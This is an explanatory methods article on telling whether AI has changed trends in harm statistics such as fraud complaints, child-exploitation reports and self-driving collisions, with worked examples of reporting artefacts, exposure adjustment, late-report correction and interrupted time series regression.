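# Detecting when AI changes the trend in incident and harm statistics

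## What it means to detect an AI-driven change

Police forces, regulators, hospitals and computer-security bodies count reported harms such as frauds, road crashes, abuse complaints and software flaws. They publish the totals by week, month or year, usually for their own purposes, such as budgeting. A sequence of these totals is called an incident series. AI systems that write persuasive text, clone voices and produce code have spread widely since late 2022, and officials and researchers now examine incident series for signs that AI is adding to the harm. Detecting an AI-driven change means showing, with a stated risk of error, that a series has departed from its earlier trend and that AI caused the departure.

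Suppose a consumer agency receives an average of 1,000 fraud reports a month in the year before a company releases a capable new AI model. In the year after, the average is 1,300, a rise of 30 per cent. A minister asks whether AI caused the increase.

The agency is invented, but the question comes up often. Apetrei (2026), in *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*, cited US Federal Trade Commission data that put individuals' fraud losses at 15.9 billion dollars in 2025, 27 per cent more than in 2024. Losses can rise while the number of frauds stays flat. CBS News, in *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*, described cyberattacks and scams as "skyrocketing due to artificial intelligence". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) bases its case that criminal misuse of AI already does substantial harm partly on fast-rising incident numbers. AI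 may well have caused much of the rise in these figures, but a rising total is weak evidence that it did.

### Whether, when and why

The minister is asking whether the series has changed, when it changed, and whether AI caused the change. A series has changed if it has left its earlier path by more than its ordinary ups and downs would explain. Within limits, the monthly counts can show whether and when this happened, but they can't show why, because a fraud wave caused by AI and one caused by a badly designed payment app can produce the same twelve counts.

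Climate science has separated detection from attribution for decades. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI AnnexVII*, the glossary to the latest full assessment by the UN's climate science panel, defines "detection" as demonstrating a change in some defined statistical sense without giving a reason for it. It defines "attribution" as weighing the contributions of several possible causes and stating how confident the analyst is. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) states that detecting a change does not imply attributing it to the suspected cause. Researchers cannot be certain of the cause without a controlled experiment on the climate, which nobody can run. In practice, they require that the change match what the suspected cause would produce and not match plausible explanations that leave that cause out.

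The same standard suits AI, since nobody can rerun 2023 without chatbots. But climate researchers can simulate a climate free of human influence and see how much it varies on its own. No comparable model of fraud or hacking exists, so analysts have to infer the normal variation in an incident series from its own past, which is often short.

The date of a change helps identify its cause, because a model cannot have caused a rise that began six months before its release. But the estimated date can depend on how the data are adjusted. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied press-reported incidents involving deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The raw count surged in 2023. After they adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, the break in the trend moved back to March 2022, before the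 public release of ChatGPT. They measured availability by the popularity of eight software projects on a code-sharing site, which is a crude proxy for use, so the earlier date is also an estimate.

The minister asked because the count had risen, and when striking data prompt a question, the same data are a poor test of the answer. The IPCC's 2007 report calls this selection bias. Suppose an analyst tests twenty unrelated series in which nothing has changed, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of error on each. The chance that at least one appears to have changed, and so comes to the minister's attention, is 64 per cent.

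### The basic ideas, on one series

Suppose the agency's monthly fraud count had already been rising by 10 reports each month for years. That slow, persistent movement is the series' *trend*. It raises the monthly average by 120 from one year to the next, so the agency should have expected about 1,120 reports a month in the year after the release even if no new model had appeared. The path the series would have followed without AI is the *counterfactual*. It can't be observed, so the analyst has to estimate it, usually by extending the earlier trend. Compared with this estimate, the rise that needs explaining is 180 reports a month, or 16 per cent, not the 30 per cent in the minister's question.

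*Seasonality* is a pattern that repeats every year. If holiday shopping always adds 150 reports in December, comparing the second half of a year with the first half makes the second half look worse by 25 reports a month on average. Comparing whole years cancels this effect.

*Noise* is the scatter of individual months around the level expected from trend and season. If frauds occurred independently of one another, chance alone would typically move a month some 33 reports above or below 1,120. Most real counts scatter more widely, since a single gang can generate hundreds of reports in a week. Analysts measure this extra scatter, called *overdispersion*, as the variance (the average squared distance from the expected value) divided by the mean, which is 1 for pure chance. A factor of 9 would triple the typical scatter, to about 100 reports. Factors closer to 1 are also common. The monthly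 hospital cases in *Volume and Structure of Maxillofacial Trauma Before, During, and After COVID-19 Restrictions* had a factor of 1.76, which widens the scatter by about a third. Ignoring overdispersion makes estimates look more precise than they are and produces too many false positives, as *The impact of COVID-19 pandemic on reported tuberculosis incidence and mortality* points out for Chinese disease counts.

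Neighbouring months also tend to be high or low together, because the same gang, scam or staffing shortage lasts from one month into the next. This *autocorrelation* means that each new month adds less information than an independent month would. If half of each month's deviation from the average carries over into the next month, a year of data estimates the average about as precisely as four or five independent months would.

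If the extra 180 reports a month are real, they could have arrived as a *step*, with 180 more from the first month onward, or as a *ramp*, with 15 extra in the first month and the excess growing by 30 each month to reach 345 in the twelfth. Both average 180 over the year and produce the headline figure of 30 per cent.

Some are much easier to catch than others. Suppose the agency raises an alarm whenever a month's count is more than 200 reports above the counterfactual, and the typical scatter is 100 reports. Assume also, in the agency's favor, that it knows the counterfactual exactly, that months are independent, and that the noise is normally distributed.

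- A *false alarm* is an alarm when nothing has changed. Here noise alone crosses the line about once in 44 months.
- *Power* is the probability of catching a change of a given size when it is real. Within three months the rule catches the step 81 per cent of the time and the ramp 19 per cent of the time.
- *Detection delay* is the time from the onset, the date when AI begins to move the series, to the alarm. It averages 2.4 months for the step and 5.4 months for the ramp.

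Real analyses do worse than this, since an estimated counterfactual carries errors of its own and months are seldom independent.

### Why AI is harder to study than a new law

Most methods for judging such changes were developed to evaluate policies. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) describes the standard design, which compares a series before and after a known date, usually with segmented regression (one line fitted before the date and another after it). Its worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. According to the paper, the design needs a clear separation between the periods before and after, and works best with outcomes that respond quickly or after a well-defined lag. AI rarely provides such a clear separation or outcomes with such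 predictable timing.

A single start date for AI-driven harm seems unlikely, since even discussion of AI on underground forums doesn't appear to have one. On one such forum, Dread, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 does mark a sharp divide. According to *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), 92.5 per cent of the AI-related content in the fraud discussions came after that day, although the period since covers only 38 per cent of the record. However, the same vocabulary appears as early as April 2018, and other forum data suggest several onsets. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that discussion of automated article-writing shifted around the arrival of Claude 2, Llama 1 and Google's Bard. Discussion of AI and jobs jumped much later, around Claude 4 and GPT-5, and discussion of voice cloning hardly changed. Both papers' forum data track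 what people discuss, which is not a direct measure of fraud.

Even one company's own launch can be hard to date. An online petition site tested an AI writing feature for about six months before launching it fully. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses the start of testing as the date for its before-and-after comparison. It treats changes between the test phase and the full launch as impossible to interpret, because access may have been widening and the feature may have been changing. This design depends on the date chosen, and Gupta and De (2026), in *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis*, list the need for a known intervention as the method's limitation.

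AI also spreads gradually, so its effects are more likely to appear as ramps than as steps, and the example above showed how a ramp affects statistical power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. Adoption exceeded 50 per cent in some countries but was probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

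A control series, meaning one exposed to the same outside influences but not to AI, is hard to find. When one province adopts a new law and its neighbour does not, an analyst can compare the two. But a new AI model usually becomes available in most of the world within days. Some places still use AI more than others, but comparing them can mislead, because a fraudster in one country can use AI against victims in another where hardly anyone has used it. A place with few AI users can therefore still have AI-enabled fraud.

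AI also keeps improving, whereas a smoking ban stays the same. Bengio and colleagues reported that during 2025, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably finish grew from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour, and later models soon exceeded that. An effect measured in one year is therefore a poor guide to the effect in the next. It could even change direction, because defenders get better tools too. If AI helps fraudsters write messages and helps banks block them, the two effects may cancel, leaving the series flat despite two large changes.

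The hardest problem is probably that AI can change how much harm gets counted as well as how much occurs. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that any raw count of incidents combines how readily people notice and report harm, how much they use the technology, and how often each use does harm. A public scare about AI scams could raise the fraud agency's total by prompting more victims to report, even if fraud hadn't increased.

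When they tried to count chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, they found two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely on news reports. Almost all of the increase came from three entries that each summarised many cases, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Cybersecurity counts have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues warn that a rise in recorded attacks could reflect AI assistance or simply better detection. AI tools that find software flaws for defenders also add entries to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which makes the 2026 counts harder to interpret.

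### The cost of a late alarm and of a false one

These are reasons to be patient, but waiting also has risks. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The fraud agency faces a small version of this dilemma when it decides where to set its alarm line.

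| Alarm line (reports above the counterfactual) | False alarms when nothing has changed | Average delay, step | Average delay, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | one in about 44 months | 2.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 300 | one in about 62 years | 8.7 months | 8.6 months |

The stricter line nearly eliminates false alarms, but the agency learns of the ramp around the ninth month instead of around the fifth. The ramp has produced 375 extra fraud reports by the end of the fifth month and 1,215 by the end of the ninth, so the stricter line allows roughly 840 more reports before anyone responds. With a ramp, each further month of waiting also adds more reports than the month before it.

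False alarms pull investigators off other work, and if AI is blamed for harm caused by a carelessly designed payment app, the app goes unfixed. False alarms also spread quickly. Abraham and colleagues describe how a post on the AI Incident Database's blog stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale, though the post was informal commentary. An agency that raises false alarms too often can expect people to take less notice when it raises a real one.

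The right alarm threshold depends mostly on the action the alarm triggers. If an analyst will only read a few hundred of the new reports, a false alarm wastes an afternoon and the threshold can be low. Hiring more call handlers requires stronger evidence that the rise is real and will last, though the agency can hire them without knowing the cause. Restricting access to an AI model helps only if AI is the reason for the rise, and the fraud count alone cannot establish that.

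## Choosing and preparing the series

A fraud enters an agency's monthly total only if a criminal attempts it and succeeds, the victim notices and reports it, and a clerk files the report under fraud. A change at any of these stages affects the total, but the total alone can't show which stage changed. The choice of series therefore limits what any later test can prove.

### From harm to count

The stages multiply:

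recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share noticed × share reported × share classed as belonging

Exposure is the amount of activity that could produce harm. For the invented agency, suppose exposure is the 10 million scam messages that residents receive each month. If one message in 1,000 succeeds, there are 10,000 frauds a month. Half the victims notice, and a quarter of those report it. The agency classes 80 per cent of the reports as fraud and the rest as consumer disputes, so it publishes a count of 1,000.

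| | Scam messages | Frauds per 1,000 messages | Noticed | Reported | Classed as fraud | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1 | 50% | 25% | 80% | 1,000 |
| Harm per message doubles | 10 million | 2 | 50% | 25% | 80% | 2,000 |
| Reporting doubles | 10 million | 1 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 2,000 |
| Every factor rises by a tenth | 11 million | 1.1 | 55% | 27.5% | 88% | 1,611 |

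Doubled harm and doubled reporting produce the same count, although doubled harm means 10,000 more victims a month. A longer series or a better test would not distinguish the two, because a test uses only the final column. To isolate the harm, an analyst needs outside information on the other four factors or a good reason to think they stayed constant.

A small change in the share of victims who report is enough to mislead. The minister's question was about 180 unexplained reports a month on top of an expected 1,120. A rise in that share from 25 to 29 per cent would be enough to produce them.

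AI can also push the factors in opposite directions. If it doubled the number of successful frauds but made them so convincing that only a quarter of victims noticed, the count would stay at 1,000.

### Changes in reporting

A reporting change is a change in who reports, what an agency counts or how it classifies reports, and it changes the count without changing the harm. For example, a 2024 US law, the REPORT Act, required technology companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking, as they already had to report abuse images. These reports go to the CyberTipline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of online child sexual exploitation, which receives far more reports from companies than from the public. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, enticement reports rose by 158 per cent from 2024 to 2025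 and trafficking reports by 323 per cent.

NCMEC credits the law with giving it a more realistic picture of how much trafficking there is. An analyst who compared these counts with the spread of AI without knowing about the law would have found a large apparent effect of AI at a plausible time.

New laws are fairly easy to spot, but a single company's decision may not be. Just over 300 companies filed nearly all of the CyberTipline's 21.3 million reports in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than 75 per cent. With so few filers, one firm's new scanning software can cause a step change in a national series.

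### Totals from all causes and AI-tagged counts

An agency that wants to find AI's effect can count all incidents or only those labelled as involving AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints from the public, now publishes both. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of the year's 1,008,597 complaints "AI Related". These make up 2.2 per cent of complaints and 4.3 per cent of reported losses.

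The total goes back to 2001, which is long for this subject, but it has not changed smoothly. Complaints rose from 288,012 in 2015 to 791,790 in 2020, before the current generation of chatbots existed. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 859,532, so complaints grew by a further 17 per cent in 2025. An AI effect is hard to see against changes of that size. If AI-related complaints doubled in 2026 and nothing else changed, the total would rise by 2.2 per cent. Even if every AI-related complaint in 2025 occurred only because of AI, those complaints would explain only 15 per cent of that year's increase.

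A narrower category reduces the dilution and keeps some of the history. Among investment-fraud complaints, 6 per cent carry the AI label. But narrow categories swing more. Investment complaints from people aged 60 and over rose by 79 per cent in 2025, and their phishing and spoofing complaints rose about seventeenfold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. The rise in phishing and spoofing complaints probably reflects some change in reporting or classification as well as more phishing. For instance, complainants don't have to give their age, and those who don't are missing from these tables.

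The AI label avoids dilution, but it depends on what victims notice and report. The FBI defines it as a reference to AI in the information reported, so it includes victims who wrongly guess that a caller's voice was synthetic and misses those who never suspect a cloned voice. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, and cites as proof the gap between $632 million of AI-linked investment losses and more than $8 billion of investment losses overall. Victims surely miss some AI use, but the gap doesn't show how much, because it would look the same if most investment scams used no AI.

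The number of complaints labelled as AI-related depends on which table an analyst uses. The FBI's breakdown by crime type adds up to 13,496, 40 per cent fewer than the headline figure. The remaining complaints may be in a category called "No Lead Value", which appears on an IC3 page of local statistics.

The label also has no earlier trend to extend, because the FBI marks it as not captured in 2023 or 2024. Growth in its first few years will therefore mix more AI crime with more labelling. Suppose criminals use AI in 100,000 reported frauds every year, and the label captures 5 per cent of them in its first year, 15 per cent in its second and 30 per cent in its third. The published series would rise sixfold, from 5,000 to 15,000 to 30,000, even though the number of AI frauds had stayed the same.

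### What the AI-linked child abuse reports contained

NCMEC's three-year-old AI tag shows how much a label's meaning can differ from what readers assume. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-linked reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a much lower figure for 2025, apparently because it excludes the 1.1 million reports from a single filer, Amazon AI Services.

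NCMEC's breakdown of the 2025 reports, all in rounded minimum figures, is as follows.

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Filed by Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, no text prompts included | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and prompting an AI to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
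| Abuse material that companies found in AI training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Without Amazon, these groups total about 330,000, about 70,000 less than the expected 400,000. EconoTimes puts the number of cases in which NCMEC could not determine AI's role at more than 200,000, not 133,000, which would close the gap.

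Amazon's reports came from automated scans of data for AI projects, not from people using AI to make abuse images. Amazon explained in a letter to Senator Grassley that it set up the account to report what these scans found before it trained on the data. The scans compared public web images with known abuse material and used a deliberately loose threshold for a match. After people reviewed the 1,098,047 items, Amazon concluded that 99.6 per cent were false positives, confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest.

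Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces public confusion over the number of AI-related reports to a single checkbox on the reporting form, labelled "Generative AI", which companies tick for many reasons. In July 2025 the New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. The public misread the figure for about six months, until Bloomberg reporters asked Amazon what its reports were.

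Pfefferkorn also concludes that reports of AI-generated material are very few, but NCMEC's later figures make that look too strong. Filers other than Amazon sent about 105,000 reports in the first half of 2025 and roughly 400,000 in the whole year, so their reports nearly tripled from the first half to the second. NCMEC counts 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material, although most of those are in the loosely worded group of 145,000. Evidence from outside the CyberTipline also points to growth. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026), though a hotline's finds depend partly on how hard its analysts look.

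The apparent growth rate depends heavily on how an analyst treats the Amazon reports. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those carried the AI tag, removing Amazon's reports from 2025 alone distorts the comparison with 2024.

| Treatment of Amazon AI Services | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in both years | 67,000 | 1.5 million | 22-fold |
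| Removed from 2025 only | 67,000 | 400,000 | 6-fold |
| Removed from both years | about 36,000 | 400,000 | 11-fold |

The tag also misses many AI-generated files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's own staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in the files labelled just over 11,000. Companies had been able to flag such files since October 2023. In the chain, the share classed as belonging therefore differed about fourteenfold depending on who classified the files.

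### Testing a media-based series against mandatory reports

Researchers can seldom check a doubtful series against a better one, but they can for self-driving cars in California. State law requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year, and penalizes companies that fail to comply. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. They describe this period as 85 months, but the dates span 74.

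The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, which means one accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Because news coverage might lag, the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

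They then used the same rules to assign each month of each series to one of six phases, which run from no evidence of harm, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

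Part of this failure is mechanical, because the news-based series had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. Those months fell in a phase that the collision series never entered, so they could not match. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, which is more than the roughly eight expected by chance but still poor agreement.

A standard algorithm for finding shifts in a series found three breaks in the news-based data and five in the collision data. Only two of the dates matched, February 2021 and November 2024. The breaks in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 appeared only in the collision data.

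Collision reports and the news-based series can move in opposite directions. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the news-based series rose over the following six months because reporters were writing about Cruise. The rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst with only that series would have had no sign that the suspension had removed a large source of collisions.

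The database was close to useless here for tracking the monthly level of harm, but this is one field with few incidents, and a denser media-based series might do better. The individual reports are still useful, since Abraham and colleagues could use them to date Waymo's first incident in California and Cruise's arrival and departure, though they already knew what had happened.

### Dividing by exposure

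According to the mileage reports, test vehicles drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The database recorded 39 self-driving incidents over the same period, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw monthly count was flat, but the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, which adds up to 1.1 over four years, compared with the average of 1.67. The count can therefore stay flat while driving becomes safer per mile, if the number of miles is growing.

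Abraham and colleagues infer that growth in deployment, not growing danger, drives the counts, which is plausible but only weakly supported by their data. The p-value for the decline in the rate is 0.274, so a slope at least this far from zero would appear more than a quarter of the time if the true rate were level. The rate's numerator is also the news-based count, which they had just found to be a poor measure of collisions. That count includes incidents outside California, while the miles do not. Dividing the mandatory collision reports by the same miles would give a cleaner rate.

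In practice analysts rarely divide each month's count by its exposure. They build the exposure into the model instead, as an *offset*:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + a + b × month

Here *a* sets the starting rate and *b* is the monthly trend in the rate. This keeps the original counts, so a month with one incident in 100,000 miles carries less weight than a month with ten incidents in a million, even though the rates are equal.

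Choosing a denominator takes more care when AI can change its size. Suppose criminals use AI to send twice as many scam messages, each as likely to succeed as before. Frauds double from 10,000 to 20,000 a month, but frauds per message stay at one in 1,000. Dividing by messages would hide the increase, while dividing by the adult population would show it. Crashes per mile can show whether self-driving cars are becoming more dangerous to use, but an analyst who wants to know whether AI is adding to total harm should divide by something that AI doesn't increase.

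### Reports that arrive late

Victims often take weeks or months to report a fraud, so the most recent months of a series are incomplete. Suppose half of the agency's reports arrive in the month of the fraud, a quarter one month later, 15 per cent two months later and 10 per cent three months later. At the end of June its records might look like this.

| Month of fraud | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Recorded so far | Share expected by now | Corrected count |
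|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 500 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| April | 520 | 260 | 156 | – | 936 | 90% | 1,040 |
| May | 550 | 275 | – | – | 825 | 75% | 1,100 |
| June | 600 | – | – | – | 600 | 50% | 1,200 |

The recorded figures fall by 40 per cent from March to June, while the number of frauds that victims will eventually report rises by 20 per cent, so an analyst who took the recorded figures at face value would mistake an increase for a steep improvement.

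The correction divides each recorded figure by the share of reports that normally arrives in that time. Epidemiologists, who face the same problem with disease reports, call this *nowcasting*. It works as long as past delays are a good guide to present ones, and the newest month is always the least certain. If 600 reports for June have arrived and the usual share is 50 per cent, the corrected figure is 1,200, but if only 45 per cent have arrived, the true figure is 1,333. Abraham and colleagues multiplied their newest month of deepfake incidents by as much as five, which also magnifies random variation by up to five times.

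Reporting delays can change even when the number of frauds does not. If the agency launches an online form and 60 per cent of reports now arrive in the first month, a steady 1,000 frauds a month will produce 600 reports in that first month. Dividing by the old 50 per cent gives 1,200, a false rise of 20 per cent. That is larger than the 16 per cent rise the minister's analyst was trying to explain, and it would appear in the newest month, where people look first.

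An analyst can avoid the correction by counting reports in the month they arrive, since those totals are complete at once, but this blurs the onset of a change. If frauds jump by 200 a month in January and stay there, the extra reports run 100 in January, 150 in February, 180 in March and 200 from April. The sudden rise in harm looks gradual in the data, so an alarm will tend to sound later. The blurring is worse for crimes that take longer to come to light. IC3 counts complaints by the year of filing, so a victim who discovers and reports in 2025 that an investment made in 2023 was a sham adds to the 2025 total.

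### A checklist before testing

An analyst should be able to answer these questions about a series before running any test on it.

- Does one definition cover the whole period? If the label or the form changed, the series should start after the change or the analyst should count both sides again under one rule. Agencies also revise old figures and companies retract reports, so it is worth keeping a dated copy of the data.
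- Is there a long enough baseline from before AI could plausibly have mattered? Two full years is the least that can separate a seasonal pattern from a trend, and a series that has swung widely in the past needs many more.
- Who has to report, since when, and who files most of the reports? The analyst should write down the date of every new law, form, scanning system or publicity campaign before looking at the counts, because it is easy to find a convenient explanation afterwards.
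- What is the denominator, does it cover the same places and dates as the count, and could AI be changing it?
- Does each record carry the date of the event as well as the date of the report? With both, an analyst can measure the delays, correct the latest months and notice when the delays themselves begin to change.

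## Testing for a change at a date chosen in advance

When an analyst suspects a date before looking at the counts, such as the release of an AI model, the usual test is interrupted time series (ITS) analysis, the before-and-after design used to study Italy's smoking ban. Most ITS analyses use segmented regression, which fits a separate line to each period.

### The equation and a worked example

The basic model is:

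count at time t = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × D + β3 × (t − T) × D + error

T is the chosen date. D is 0 before T and 1 from T onward. The error is the scatter around the lines.

- β0 is the *starting level*, the height of the earlier line at time zero.
- β1 is the *old trend*, the change per period before the date.
- β2 is the *change of level*, the gap at T between the new line and the old line extended. A step shows up here.
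- β3 is the *change of trend*, the amount by which the new line is steeper than the old one. A ramp shows up here.

After T, the counterfactual is β0 + β1 × t, and the estimated excess is β2 + β3 × (t − T).

The invented fraud agency from earlier has an average number of monthly reports for each of eight quarters. A company releases a new AI model at the start of quarter 5.

| Quarter | Reports a month | Old line | Excess |
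|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 945 | 955 | |
| 2 | 1,015 | 985 | |
| 3 | 985 | 1,015 | |
| 4 | 1,055 | 1,045 | |
| 5 | 1,230 | 1,075 | 155 |
| 6 | 1,250 | 1,105 | 145 |
| 7 | 1,310 | 1,135 | 175 |
| 8 | 1,410 | 1,165 | 245 |

Ordinary least squares picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. For the first four quarters it gives β0 = 925 and β1 = 30, which projects 1,075 for the fifth quarter. The line through the last four quarters starts at 1,210 and rises by 60 a quarter, so β2 is 1,210 − 1,075 = 135 and β3 is 60 − 30 = 30. The excess over the earlier trend averages 180 reports a month, or 2,160 over the year.

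The counts scatter by about 30 around the two lines, so the estimates are uncertain. If the quarters are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the step runs from about 12 to 258. The interval for the change of trend runs from −23 to 83, which includes zero. The interval for the average excess runs from 20 to 340 reports a month. More than nine-tenths of the variance in that last estimate comes from extending the old line, because four quarters give a poor estimate of its slope and the error grows with every quarter of extrapolation.

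Software and textbooks differ in how they write the last term. The equation in Lopez Bernal and colleagues' tutorial multiplies D by t instead of by (t − T). Both versions fit the same lines, but in the tutorial's version β2 measures the gap between the pre-release and post-release lines at time zero, five quarters before the release. In the example, β2 becomes −15. An analyst who read that as the change in level would wrongly report that fraud fell slightly when the model came out.

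The analyst should also decide in advance what shape of change to look for. Lopez Bernal and colleagues sketch six, including a step, a ramp, a ramp that starts after a lag and a step that fades. They advise choosing a shape based on how the cause works, because picking the one that best fits the counts makes it more likely that chance variation will be mistaken for an effect. For the Italian smoking ban, they chose a step alone because earlier evidence suggested that the acute heart risk from secondhand smoke disappears quickly.

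### Modelling choices and what they guard against

A straight line can predict negative counts. *Reported clinical breast examination activity in Bangladesh, 2019–2025*, an ITS analysis of monthly examinations, notes that its fitted values may fall below zero in quiet months. A Poisson model avoids this by fitting lines to the logarithm of the expected count. Its exponentiated coefficients are ratios, and the model of the smoking ban gives a ratio of 0.894, or 11 per cent fewer admissions for acute heart problems.

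Taking the logarithm also changes the counterfactual from growth by a fixed number to growth by a fixed percentage. Suppose a series stands at 1,000 and is rising by 10 a month. After five years, it would reach 1,600 if it kept rising by 10 a month, and 1,817 if it rose by 1 per cent a month. The difference of 217 is larger than the excess the minister asked about, and it comes entirely from the choice of model.

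Poisson models don't account for overdispersion. One remedy is to scale up the standard errors, which widens the confidence intervals. In the smoking-ban example, scaling raised the upper limit of the seasonally adjusted ratio from 0.933 to 0.953. Another remedy is to use a negative binomial model, in which the variance is the mean plus α times the mean squared. The study of facial injuries mentioned earlier, *Volume and Structure of Maxillofacial Trauma Before, During, and After COVID-19 Restrictions*, estimated α at 0.0119. At a mean of 1,000 reports a month, even a value that small would make the variance almost 13 times the mean.

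Seasonal terms keep a December peak from being mistaken for an effect of a model released in November. An analyst can add a coefficient for each calendar month except a baseline month, as the Bangladesh analysis does. This can fit any seasonal pattern but requires eleven coefficients. A sine and cosine pair requires only two but assumes a smooth annual wave. With only two or three years of data, the pair is often the better choice, though it will blur a sharp holiday spike.

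Autocorrelation is harder to deal with. Ordinary least squares still gets the lines right on average, but its standard errors come out too small. The common corrections work differently:

- *Newey-West* keeps the ordinary lines and recalculates their standard errors from the pattern of leftover errors.
- *Prais-Winsten* estimates how much of each month's error carries over into the next, subtracts that share from the data and fits the lines again.
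- *ARIMA* regression estimates the lines and the carry-over together.
- *Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) also models the carry-over, and allows for the information that estimating the lines has already used up. An extra step, the Satterthwaite adjustment, widens its intervals further for short series.

None of these methods fully corrects for autocorrelation. In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) simulated 800 scenarios with 10,000 series each, from 6 to 100 points long. Every method underestimated the autocorrelation, and most of the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value less than 95 per cent of the time. With autocorrelated data, the intervals from ordinary least squares became less reliable as the series grew longer. Turner and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares for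 series with fewer than 12 points and restricted maximum likelihood (REML) for longer ones.

Many analysts test for autocorrelation first and correct for it only if they find some. The simulations suggest that this is unreliable. With 48 points and a true carry-over of 0.2, the widely used Durbin-Watson test detected the autocorrelation in 7 per cent of series, wrongly indicated none in 63 per cent, and was inconclusive in the rest.

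The problem is worse for count models. *A novel correction method for modelling parameter-driven autocorrelated time series* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard count regression assumes independent observations, and that existing corrections for autocorrelation can still give too many false positives. The paper's own correction kept false positives under control once a series had about 340 points. That is six and a half years of weekly counts or 28 years of monthly ones, so few AI-related series are long enough. When counts run to thousands a month, fitting a straight line with REML errors is often a sensible compromise.

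Some causes take effect over a known period, such as the months in which a bank switches its branches to a new system. An analyst can give that transition its own segment, or leave it out, so that partly affected months don't distort the trend line before or after it. But this requires an end date, and AI adoption doesn't have one yet. When Xu and colleagues studied drink-driving rules in Shenzhen, they instead let the effect follow a curve over time, whereas a model with a single step would have averaged the early and later effects. They estimated that the rules had cut road injuries by 8 per cent after one year, with an interval that included zero, and by 45 per cent after three.

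The baseline has to be long enough to show whether the trend was already curving. Suppose a series runs 100, 110, 130, 160, 200, 250, 310, 380 over eight quarters. Each rise is 10 larger than the one before, with no break in the pattern. If the change date is set after the fourth quarter, segmented regression estimates that the trend tripled from 20 to 60 a quarter, with a p-value below 0.001. Four quarters of baseline are too few to reveal the curve, and many AI-related harms were already accelerating like this before any particular model appeared. But Lopez Bernal and colleagues caution that very old data can also mislead if the trend was different then.

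### Six methods on the same 190 series

*Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) examines how much the choice of method matters on real data. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 public-health ITS studies published between 2013 and 2017 and recovered 190 usable series, most of them by reading points off published graphs. They ran the same segmented regression on each series with six methods: ordinary least squares, Newey-West, Prais-Winsten, ARIMA, and REML with and without the Satterthwaite adjustment.

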